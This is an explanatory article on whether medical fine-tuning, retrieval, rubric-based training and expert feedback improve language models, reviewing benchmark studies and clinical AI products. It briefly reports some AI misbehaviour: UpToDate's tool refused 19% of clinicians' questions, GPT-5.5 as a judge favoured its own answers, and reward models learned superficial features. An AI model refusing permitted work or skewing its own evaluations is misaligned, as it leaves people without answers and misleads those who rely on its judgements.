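A specialised model should at least know its field's vocabulary. Keng and Sun (September 2026) tested this in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* by comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, with Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, which was fine-tuned on medical text.

In the first task, the models read an extract from a health record and had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. In the second, they had to determine whether a term in a record was medical jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. Half of the 2,990 terms in the second task counted as jargon. The table also includes results from a later adjustment called reweighting.

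| Model | Understanding jargon | Identifying jargon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose | 76.1% | 58.8% |
| Medical | 74.1% | 53.1% |
| General-purpose, reweighted | 76.9% | 57.8% |
| Medical, reweighted | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| Guessing | 20% | 50% |

The medical model did worse on both tasks. The gap in understanding is small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (73.8–78.2% for the general-purpose model and 71.8–76.3% for the medical one). With a differently worded prompt, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. The gap in identification is more reliable, ranging from about 4 to 9 points across five versions of the prompt.

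Both models classified the same terms, so their mistakes can be compared directly. The general-purpose model was right on 368 terms that the medical model got wrong, and the medical model was right on 197 that the general-purpose model got wrong. On all the others, they were both right or both wrong. The difference in accuracy is therefore

(368 − 197) / 2,990 = 5.7 percentage points.

Of the medical model's 368 errors, 367 were ordinary terms that it labelled as jargon, such as "elevated", "vaccination" and "tablet". The general-purpose model made 197 errors, and 196 of them were pieces of jargon that it missed, including "dressings" for wounds and "compression" as a treatment for vein disease.

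The medical model correctly flagged 195 more of the 1,495 jargon terms than the general-purpose model did, but it also wrongly flagged 366 more of the 1,495 ordinary terms. This is what would happen if fine-tuning had lowered the model's threshold for calling something jargon. A loss of medical knowledge would have made it miss more jargon as well. The stricter prompt in Ho and colleagues' test of research designs had a comparable effect, because it made models reject more designs, both sound and unsound.

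The medical model was also overconfident, whereas the general-purpose model's confidence was closer to its accuracy.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Keng and Sun divided each model's output into contributions from 1,056 components and measured how well each component did the tasks alone. Mostly the same components did best in both models. Fine-tuning seems to have left the relevant knowledge where it was and given more influence to components that make the answer "jargon" more likely. The method measures only each component's direct effect on the output, so it could have missed changes in how components affect one another.

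Keng and Sun reweighted the models' components by training one multiplier for each, using 1,200 example terms for the identification task, and kept the models' own weights fixed. This reduced the influence of the components that favoured "jargon" and raised the medical model's accuracy on identification from 53.1% to 56.1%. The gap with the general-purpose model halved, from 5.7 points to 2.7, although Keng and Sun write in the abstract that reweighting closes it. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore be recovered without any new medical knowledge. Reweighting barely changed the medical model's score for understanding jargon, so a shifted threshold doesn't explain the smaller gap on that task.

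Some of the medical model's 367 false alarms may also have been reasonable answers, since experts had originally marked all the terms as words in health records that people with no more than a seventh-grade education might find difficult. Keng and Sun then used software to relabel a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close to an everyday one.

The study covers one pair of small models and one medical training recipe. It can't show whether the medical text or some other part of UltraMedical's training caused the shift, and a larger model might respond differently. Keng and Sun tried to train their own version under controlled conditions, but the resulting models were too unreliable to use.

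## Whether specialised models outperform general ones

The claim that specialised models are better can mean that a fine-tuned model beats its own base model, or that it beats the best general-purpose model. Beating the base model shows that the extra training worked, but the comparison with the best general model matters more to a dietitian choosing a tool. A fine-tuned model can beat its base model and still lose to the best general one, because developers usually fine-tune models they can download, and most of the strongest general-purpose models are available only through their owners' services.

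The answer has also changed over time. According to *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), training on medical text was an advantage when language models were small and computing power was limited. ChatGPT-3.5 then scored at or near the pass mark on questions from the American medical licensing examination without specialised training. Since then, medical models have had to compete with general models that can already answer many medical questions.

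### Medical models and their base models

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Jeong, Garg and colleagues compared seven medical models with the general models they were built from. The models in each pair differed only in the medical model's additional training on medical text, such as research papers and clinical guidelines. Both answered multiple-choice questions from medical examinations, research abstracts and nine medical subjects, including nutrition.

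Small changes in a prompt's layout can affect a language model's score, and a layout that suits one model seldom suits another. If researchers choose a prompt that works well for the medical model and use it for both, they put the base model at a disadvantage. Jeong and colleagues therefore tried up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples for each model on practice questions, then tested each model with its best combination. They also resampled the test questions 10,000 times to check whether each difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

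When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical models did significantly better than their base models in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the rest. Only BioMistral 7B consistently improved on its base model, and both scored fairly poorly. Clinical Camel 70B did not, even though its training data included 4,000 questions from MedQA, one of the test's question sets. When the researchers used the same prompt for every model and ignored statistical uncertainty, medical training looked more useful than it was. They suggest that medical training added little because the base models may already have learned from much of the same medical text.

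More recent medical models have done better. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, six of them medical, on 30 sets of medical tasks. They ranked the models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged across the tasks. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, won about half of its comparisons (a win rate of 0.502). Win rate doesn't measure the share of questions a model answers correctly, and it depends on which other models are tested, so adding weak models would raise MedGemma's figure.

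The table shows win rates on the 19 sets of tasks whose answers software can check.

| Medical model | Win rate | Base model | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 |
| AntAngelMed, according to the paper's text | 0.552 | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 |
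| AntAngelMed, according to the paper's table | 0.489 | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.487 |

The paper gives two sets of figures for AntAngelMed. The text reports a gain of 0.035, but a table of individual models implies a gain of only 0.002. The table is probably right, because the paper cites AntAngelMed as a model that did badly for its size, and the text's win rate of 0.552 would put it slightly above the average of 0.546 for large models. The evidence that medical training improved this model at all is therefore weak.

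The MedGemma models show the clearest gains. Baichuan-M2 also beat its base model, but its developers had trained it to reason step by step, unlike the base model, so the medical material may not explain the difference. Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than its base model on the checkable tasks but better on open-ended ones, with a win rate of 0.568 against 0.516.

Warner and colleagues conclude that medical training helps, while Jeong and colleagues found that it mostly didn't. They may differ because Jeong and colleagues' 2024 study examined continued pretraining on medical text, whereas Warner and colleagues see Baichuan-M2's results as a sign of what post-training on medical tasks can do. Warner and colleagues may also have favoured the medical models by using one prompt per task instead of finding the best prompt for each model. Eight of their 30 task sets also come with public training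 questions, which could have given an advantage to any medical model trained on them.

Formatting probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models were less likely to follow instructions about answer format, and the researchers accepted correct answers in an unexpected form. Stricter marking would have lowered the medical models' scores. But Jeong and colleagues also tested models that could reply only with the letter of an option, and got similar results.

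### Medical models and the best general models

Even a model that gains from medical training can remain far behind the best models. The next table shows win rates for some of the models Warner and colleagues tested. A dash means they did not report an open-ended result.

| Model | Type | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | General | 0.663 | 0.471 |
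| GPT-5.1 | General | 0.640 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.626 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 0.624 | 0.639 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Medical | 0.598 | 0.568 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Medical | 0.552 | 0.476 |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 0.502 | – |

General-purpose models took the first seven places on the checkable tasks, and the specialised model Baichuan-M3 came eighth. Medical training closed only about a fifth of the gap between MedGemma 27B's base model and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to size and general quality, since average win rates rose from 0.373 for the smallest models to 0.645 for the proprietary ones.

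Medical training made more difference among models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Baichuan-M2, which has 32 billion weights, beat some much larger general models, including MiniMax M2, which has 230 billion. Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of about the same size as Baichuan-M2, scored slightly higher than it on the checkable tasks (0.559 to 0.552) but lower on the open-ended ones (0.413 to 0.476). A developer who spends months on a medical model may find that the next general model matches it.

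Baichuan-M3's best result was third place on the open-ended tasks, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Language models graded those answers. A small OpenAI model was one of the judges for nearly all the tasks, and OpenAI models took the top two places, so the ranking may partly reflect bias towards a familiar style.

### Predictions from hospital records

General models do worse when a task depends on information that is not in public text. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of small models pretrained on 627 billion tokens from the internet and 80 billion tokens of patient records (about 11% of the total) from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York.

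The researchers then tested models on five predictions that hospitals need, such as whether a patient will return within 30 days and whether an insurer will refuse to pay. They measured performance with AUROC (also called AUC), on which random guessing scores 50%. Without training on the tasks, both general and specialised models scored between 36.6% and 71.7% on four of the five, and did better on the fifth, predicting deaths.

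After supervised fine-tuning on the tasks, the one-billion-weight version of Lang1 beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by about 4% to 7%. It also beat general models up to 671 times its size that had not been fine-tuned, by about 2% to 24%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such predictions require fine-tuning on the task, and that earlier training on patient records makes this fine-tuning more efficient.

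The test notes probably resembled the training records closely, but this is less of a problem than it would be in an examination, because a hospital would use the model on similar records. Lang1 also worked on records from another health system, so not everything it learned was specific to one hospital.

A comparable task in nutrition might be predicting from a clinic's records which patients will abandon their diets. A model can't learn how one clinic's patients behave from published research. Questions about the evidence on red meat are different, because the studies are public and a general model has probably already learned from many of them. Specialised training should therefore help most in sciences whose data rarely appear in public text, though this experiment covers only hospital tasks.

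### Retrieval and fine-tuning on the same nutrition questions

Retrieval is an alternative to fine-tuning. Two studies adapted the same general-purpose model, Llama 3 70B, one by adding retrieval and the other by fine-tuning. Both used the same 30 questions about diet and heart disease.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement*, Parameswaran, Bernard and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 access to about 15,000 words of dietary guidance from the American Heart Association. Software divided the guidance into passages and converted each passage and question into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. It then added the five passages closest in meaning to the question to the model's input.

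The researchers chose the models in May 2024. They also tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 without the guidance, and Perplexity, which searches the web for its own sources. They asked every question three times, and three reviewers judged the answers. A question counted as partly appropriate if its answers were inconsistent, with at least one reviewer rejecting at least one of the three.

| Model | Inappropriate (of 30) | Partly appropriate (of 30) | Harm score (0 to 1) | Reading level (US school grade) |
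| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 with retrieval | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 17 | 0.26 | 9.4 |
| Perplexity | 10 | 11 | 0.23 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3 | 12 | 6 | 0.53 | 9.0 |

Retrieval reduced the number of inappropriate results from 12 to one, a large improvement for a simple change. But the reviewers judged the answers against the American Heart Association's guidelines, the same documents the model was given, and these gave explicit guidance on 28 of the 30 questions. The test shows that the model could use the right document, but not that a search system would find it among thousands of conflicting studies.

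The instructions also differed. The model with retrieval received a worked example and an instruction to refer users to a dietitian or doctor if the passages did not contain an answer. Some of the improvement may have come from these changes rather than from the documents.

The harm score should also be interpreted carefully, because the reviewers defined harm broadly. They objected to an answer that recommended 55–60% of energy from carbohydrate because some patients need less, although the guideline's range is 45–60%. Other complaints were more serious. For example, some answers listed benefits of the ketogenic diet for the heart, although the diet fits poorly with heart-healthy eating according to the guideline.

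Perplexity's results show how much retrieval depends on the documents. It could search the whole web, yet it gave inappropriate answers to 10 questions. When the researchers asked about heart-healthy, high-protein snacks, it cited eight pages from Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, and none from the American Heart Association. Perplexity probably also used a different underlying model, so the sources may not explain all of the difference. Llama 3 with retrieval also gave answers that were harder to read than the other models' answers, and it cited a nonexistent page in support of an answer about protein.

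In *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children*, Nakamura, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B with a form of low-rank adaptation. They wrote 2,481 examples, one for each food in Japan's official food composition tables, and used 90% of them for training. A typical example gave a woman's height, weight and body fat, then suitable meals and an explanation of how dietitians and obstetricians would reach that advice.

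Three registered dietitians judged the answers to the 30 questions. On average, they considered 18 of the original model's answers appropriate and 27 of the fine-tuned model's. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this large improvement, because the training examples were mainly about choosing foods to suit a woman's body measurements, while the questions covered subjects such as salt, drinks and popular diets.

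This difference makes it harder to tell what the model learned. A food table lists the sodium in soy sauce, but not how much sodium a person with heart disease should eat. The model may have learned to give practical advice as the specialists' explanations did, using facts it already had. That would fit Gekhman and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use its existing knowledge. The fine-tuned model also had a prompt that forbade definite diagnoses. If the original model did not have the same prompt, the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the training.

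The two studies don't show whether retrieval or fine-tuning works better. Retrieval left one inappropriate result out of 30, and fine-tuning left an average of three, but different people judged the answers by different rules. A fair comparison would have the same dietitians judge answers from the original model, the fine-tuned model, the model with retrieval, and the model with both fine-tuning and retrieval.

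Nakamura and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is more dependable because even the model with retrieval changed its sodium target between attempts in the earlier study by Parameswaran and colleagues. In the examples published from that study, however, Perplexity gave the varying limits of 1,500, 2,000 and 2,300 mg a day. Llama 3 with retrieval varied its emphasis but gave no daily limit. Repeated answers also differ because the software chooses tokens partly at random, and fine-tuning doesn't remove that randomness.

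They also point out that a fine-tuned model can run inside a hospital without a network connection, which helps protect children's records. This is an advantage over a service such as ChatGPT, but a weaker argument against retrieval, because a hospital could also store 15,000 words of guidance on the same computer as the model.

A model can give good answers without helping the people who read them. Nakamura and colleagues invited 121 women with children under 14 to use the fine-tuned model in one session of 15 to 20 minutes. Each woman first saw a simulation of her child's future risk of being overweight, then chatted with the model for up to five minutes. Average ratings on the main questions, including whether the women intended to change their habits, were above 4.9 out of 5.

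Those ratings are poor evidence of a benefit. The study had no control group, and the women answered immediately after using a system the researchers had just shown them. The researchers did not check later whether anyone ate differently. Even if some did, the simulation of the child's future might have persuaded them without the chat, and the original Llama 3 might have worked as well as the fine-tuned version.

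### Clinical products and general models

Doctors can already use specialised products such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, but two studies from 2026 reached conflicting results on whether these products are better than general-purpose models. In Jung and colleagues' test, about half of OpenEvidence's answers contradicted systematic reviews.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared both products with three leading general models. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the general models. All three outperformed both products on each of three tests: 500 examination questions from MedQA, 500 prompts from OpenAI's HealthBench set of health conversations, and 100 questions that clinicians had asked a version of GPT at NYU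 Langone.

The clinicians' questions provide the best evidence. Twelve doctors rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the general models averaged 3.52 to 3.62, compared with 3.27 for Google's AI Overview and 3.24 and 3.17 for the clinical products OpenEvidence and UpToDate. Doctors' ratings of the same answer often differed by a point, but all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical products overall.

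The general models' lead may not come mainly from better medical knowledge. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they produced harmful or invented statements. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. OpenEvidence's lowest score was 2.84 for clarity, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. If its overall score is a simple average of the four ratings, the other three averaged about 3.37, which is closer to the general models' scores but still below them.

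The reviewers had serious objections to the first version. It had no human judges, and OpenAI had made the HealthBench test, the model that graded the answers, and one of the best-performing systems. In response, the researchers added the clinicians' questions and replaced the single judge with a panel of three models from different companies. One reviewer replied that using judges from the same companies as the systems being tested was still a problem, and that the doctors' ratings should be the main evidence.

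The *Peer Review File* records several other complaints. The general models may have seen the public test questions during training. The researchers used the general models through a programming interface but had to type questions into the clinical products' websites, where hidden settings can shorten or reshape an answer. The study did not compare the systems' citation quality, although this is one of the main reasons for using a clinical reference tool. A reviewer objected to the broad conclusion that specialisation doesn't help, and the researchers limited it to "particular tasks".

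The study cannot show whether fine-tuning works, because the companies have not disclosed how they built their products. Each product may use fine-tuning, retrieval or both, and may run on a weaker base model than its rivals. Testing the effect of fine-tuning would require comparing the same product with and without it. The study's comparison is still useful to a doctor choosing between finished products, if the doctor's questions resemble those in the test.

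OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company complained about contaminated test questions and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, a senior member of the research team, replied that the team stood by the study and had made the disclosures the journal required. Oermann also worked on the Lang1 models, so the same group has published evidence both for and against specialised models outperforming general ones.

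### The opposite result

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a specialised product outperformed the general models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The researchers used 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. They showed 149 doctors pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialties and asked which was better.

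The doctors could also rate two answers as about equal, so a system can be ahead with a win rate below 50%. They rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7% and about equal in 40.3%. Its win difference, which is wins minus losses, was therefore 30.3 percentage points. The table shows each system's average win difference against the other three, in percentage points.

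| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

Many of the ties were probably between two acceptable answers. In one published example, the question was which blood tests a patient needs every year after weight-loss surgery. One answer included thiamine, a B vitamin, for everyone, while the other recommended testing it only in patients with vomiting, nerve problems or other risk factors. A doctor might prefer the simpler list or the more selective one, but that wouldn't show that the other answer was wrong.

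OpenEvidence's role in the study is a reason for caution. The company supplied the questions, emailed 12,000 doctors and carried out the survey, although the researchers were not affiliated with it and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the doctors completed the survey, and about half of those already had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence also led among doctors without accounts, but by less. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which leaves little time to check a drug dose or open a source.

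Answer length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result. It gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long. OpenEvidence also won on questions from HealthBench, which did not come from its users, though its win difference for accuracy fell to 14.1 points.

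Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above OpenEvidence in the study by Vishwanath and colleagues and below it in the one by Feng and colleagues, so the choice of general model can't fully explain why the results conflict. OpenEvidence may have improved in the months between the studies. The first study also used OpenEvidence through its website, while the second used a programming interface, which avoids cut-off or badly formatted answers.

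The result may depend most on where the questions come from. General models performed better when Vishwanath and colleagues took clinical questions from people using a version of GPT, but OpenEvidence performed better when Feng and colleagues took theirs from people using OpenEvidence. Doctors probably learn which questions each tool answers well and choose between them accordingly. A fairer test would collect questions before doctors choose a tool.

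The general models could search the web in both studies, so neither study shows how a model performs with only its stored knowledge. Any advantage a clinical product has may therefore come from its choice of sources or the way it presents an answer to a doctor.

Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers. The models usually agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. On a scale from −1 (reversed ranking) to 1 (same ranking), agreement with the doctors averaged −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.27 for Claude, 0.47 for Gemini and −0.07 for the three combined. GPT-5.5 also strongly favoured its own answers. These results weaken any ranking that depends on language models as judges, including the open-ended results that put Baichuan-M3 in third place.

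Both studies measured doctors' opinions of answers, not what happened to patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, looks up drug doses in the specialised tool OpenEvidence and asks a general-purpose model for a second opinion on difficult cases.

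## Expert feedback in training and in use

Specialists can also improve a model's answers by judging or correcting them. Feedback given while the developer is training the model changes its weights and can affect every later answer, whereas feedback given while using the model enters its input and affects only that conversation. For example, a dietitian could tell GPT-6 Luna in a chat that the 1,500 kcal a day it planned for a woman with kidney disease is too little, and the model could rewrite the plan, but the next dietitian to ask about a similar patient might still get 1,500 kcal.

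### How preference training uses a choice

Preference training, which may also be a cause of overstatement, usually has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A specialist picks the better one, and the developer collects thousands of such choices.
3. The developer trains a reward model to score answers so that the chosen ones tend to score higher.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable.

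The third step normally relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two rewards, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose "oats lowered cholesterol in adults over 60" has a reward of 1.2 and "oats lower cholesterol" has a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1, so P is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. The reward model predicts that about 73 of 100 specialists would choose the narrower sentence. If the specialist in the training data chose it, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the specialist chose the other sentence, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the reward model more.

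A choice doesn't record the specialist's reasons. A dietitian may have picked the sentence about adults over 60 because it was more accurate or because it sounded more scientific, and the reward model has to infer the reason from many other choices. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that such models need many comparisons and tend to learn superficial features, such as an answer's length, formatting or the raters' biases.

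### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A rubric states the reasons in advance as a list of weighted criteria. The best-known collection of medical rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something good, and costs up to 10 if it describes something bad. A language model reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is then

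score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

The following invented rubric is for an answer about a cohort study of a dietary supplement.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describes the result as an association | +5 | Yes |
| Gives the absolute risk | +3 | No |
| Recommends an unsafe dose | −4 | Yes |

The answer earns 5 − 4 = 1 point of a possible 8, or 12.5%. It therefore beats a harmless but useless answer, which would meet none of the three criteria and score 0. An answer that met all three but included the unsafe dose would score 50%. One solution is a larger penalty, such as −10 points, which would prevent any answer with an unsafe dose from scoring above −2. Ruíz Núñez (2026), in *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses*, proposes a stricter solution for advice to people with cancer, in which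 an answer with a serious safety fault fails however good the rest of it is. That framework has not yet had a validation study.

Papers differ on whether HealthBench lets a single answer score below zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer about a patient with haemophilia who was still bleeding after treatment. The answer recommended fluids (+7) but never told the user to call for emergency help (−10), and it missed two criteria worth 18 points, so it scored −3 out of 25, or −12%. The scoring code printed in the paper raises any negative score to zero, so this answer would count the same as one that said nothing useful. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official method as allowing negative scores for single conversations, which lets a dangerous answer lower a model's average.

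### Whether rubrics help on new questions

A rubric can also serve as the reward in training. Gunjal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, write 16 answers to each question. A second model, GPT-4o mini, scored the answers using the rubric, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more probable. Unlike right-or-wrong marking, a rubric can rank answers that are all flawed, because one may earn 5 of 8 points and another only 1.

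They trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the training used | Score on new questions |
| --- | --- |
| Experts' answers, for the model to imitate | 20.4% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10 by the judge | 23.9% |
| The same ratings, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
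| Rubrics written by a model that had the reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics led to scores 11 points higher than simple ratings did, so what the model learned from the criteria carried over to new questions. But a model given a good answer to work from wrote equally useful rubrics. The 1.1-point gap between the last two rows is weak evidence of a difference, since a run that the paper describes in nearly the same way scored 37.2%. Specialists may therefore contribute as much by writing one good answer as by writing a list of criteria.

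GPT-4o mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that judge scores highly. This can't explain why a model that Gunjal and colleagues trained with rubrics on science questions also did better on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions that need no judge. The relative gain was up to 7% over training on simple ratings. But language models wrote those rubrics, so the result is better evidence for using rubrics than for using experts.

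A larger project, *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), separated the physicians' contribution from the machine's. The researchers collected 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two answers. Three physicians chose the better answer, and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric to match the majority's choice. One physician then suggested corrections to the rubric, and another checked the result. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B once with the machine's drafts and once with the physicians' versions. None of the tests in the table came from the training questions.

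| Test | Before training | Machine drafts | Physicians' versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, all questions | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| HealthBench, hard questions | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| Medical reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
| Medical language understanding | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 |
| Medical safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 |

This is probably the best evidence that specialists' corrections improve a model's answers to unfamiliar questions. The physicians' versions gave better results on five of the six tests. But on the hard HealthBench questions, the machine drafts alone produced 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the physicians' work made the model more consistent in safety-critical situations, but the machine drafts gave better results on the separate test of safety and ethics.

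The jump in creative writing is surprising for a model trained only on medical questions. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to better general habits, such as following the user's intent and organising an answer. If so, some of the gain on HealthBench may also come from these habits rather than a better grasp of medicine. They write that the method didn't substantially improve reasoning, although the physicians' versions raised the reasoning score by 6.9 points.

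In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts compared research plans written by a model before and after the same kind of rubric training, and preferred the later plans 70% of the time. The average rating rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, so many of the preferred plans were probably only slightly better. A version trained on medical research goals also wrote better plans for machine-learning goals.

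Imitation worked much less well. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions, using the physicians' rubrics and model answers, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the results. Its score on those questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions showed no lasting improvement. Imitating experts' answers also came last in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison. Nakamura and colleagues' nutrition model did improve after training on written examples. Even so, specialists with limited time may do more good by judging a model's answers than by writing answers for it to copy.

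None of these experiments trained a model to appraise nutrition studies. HealthBench gives points to answers that contain what a physician would want to see, such as a warning or a question about symptoms. A model can learn to warn about confounding without being able to tell which cohort study handled it badly.

### A panel on Gemini's nutrition answers

Google has commissioned expert feedback on nutrition. From 2023 to 2025, Google Health funded a team that included several registered dietitians at Tufts University, according to the Food is Medicine Institute's *Improving Nutrition Information Quality with Google AI*. The team helped compile a set of nutrition questions and answers. Google then asked the National Academy of Medicine, an American body that advises on health, for an independent evaluation.

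The National Academy of Medicine's *Validating Health Information Provided by GenAI* sets out the plan. A panel of nine nutrition and public health experts rates answers to 100 common nutrition questions. A Gemini-based model wrote some of the answers alone, and others draw on information from human experts. The panellists do not know which are which. At least two of them rate each answer independently on four dimensions:

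- accuracy, which covers agreement with the best evidence, consistency with medical consensus and relevance across the population
- safety, meaning how likely the answer is to cause harm and how serious the harm could be
- completeness, especially where a gap could affect someone's health
- overall quality, a single judgement that takes in the other three.

Google plans to use the ratings and an updated set of questions and answers to refine its model, which would turn an evaluation into training feedback. The Academy also plans a paper on the method and its lessons.

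No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Food Tank's *Asking Serious Questions About AI's Role in Food Is Medicine* (2026) described Google's work with Tufts as still under way in June and gave no findings from the panel.

Google paid the Academy $140,000 for staff time and the publication, and the panellists work unpaid. Google's staff attend working meetings to review and clarify the evaluations, but the panellists make their ratings independently. Two panellists disclosed funding from food industry groups, including the National Cattlemen's Beef Association and the Almond Board of California. Blinding limits bias for or against the model, but it doesn't limit the influence of a rater's views on foods such as beef.

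The definition of accuracy may cause more trouble than the funding. An answer can fit one reading of the best evidence and still differ from the consensus. The panel includes Bradley Johnston, who led the 2019 guideline on red meat, and Qi Sun of Harvard's school of public health, which rejected the guideline on its Nutrition Source website. If two such experts rated the same answer about red meat, their scores might differ because of this dispute rather than the answer itself. The ratings will be more useful if the Academy publishes them for each question.

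A test of the refined model would also need new questions, because training on the panel's comments could teach it the answers to these 100.

### Correcting a draft over several rounds

Most specialists will never help train a model, but anyone can correct an answer in a chat. A dietitian might, for example, tell a model that a plan's target of 1,500 kcal is too low. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee et al., 2025) describes three ways such corrections go wrong.

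- The model fixes the target but changes the protein limit, which was right.
- The model ignores the correction and repeats 1,500 kcal.
- The model raises the target to 1,700 kcal but makes a new mistake in the menu that follows from it.

Choi and colleagues suspected that old mistakes cause some of this, because they remain in the conversation and the model keeps reading them. They tested an alternative in which the user edits the draft directly and deletes whatever depended on the error. The model then continues from the corrected text as if it had written the correction itself.

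The table shows the share of questions two models had answered correctly at the start and after nine rounds of feedback. The GPQA questions required written answers instead of multiple-choice answers. In the third row, the model received the edited draft as a new message, with the old conversation still in its input.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Gemma 3 4B, mathematics |
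| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (first answer) | 10.3% | 5.6% | 55.0% | 49.2% |
| Ordinary comments | 46.0% | 27.0% | 86.2% | 82.8% |
| Edited draft in a new message | 61.1% | 51.6% | 85.8% | 84.6% |
| Direct edits | 69.1% | 53.2% | 92.8% | 87.6% |

On GPQA, ordinary comments raised Qwen's score from 10% to 46%, and direct edits raised it to 69%. Most of the extra gain came from putting the correction in the right place in the draft, since the edited draft helped considerably even when the old conversation was kept. In mathematics, where ordinary comments already worked well, the edited draft made little difference, and most of the advantage came from starting without the old conversation.

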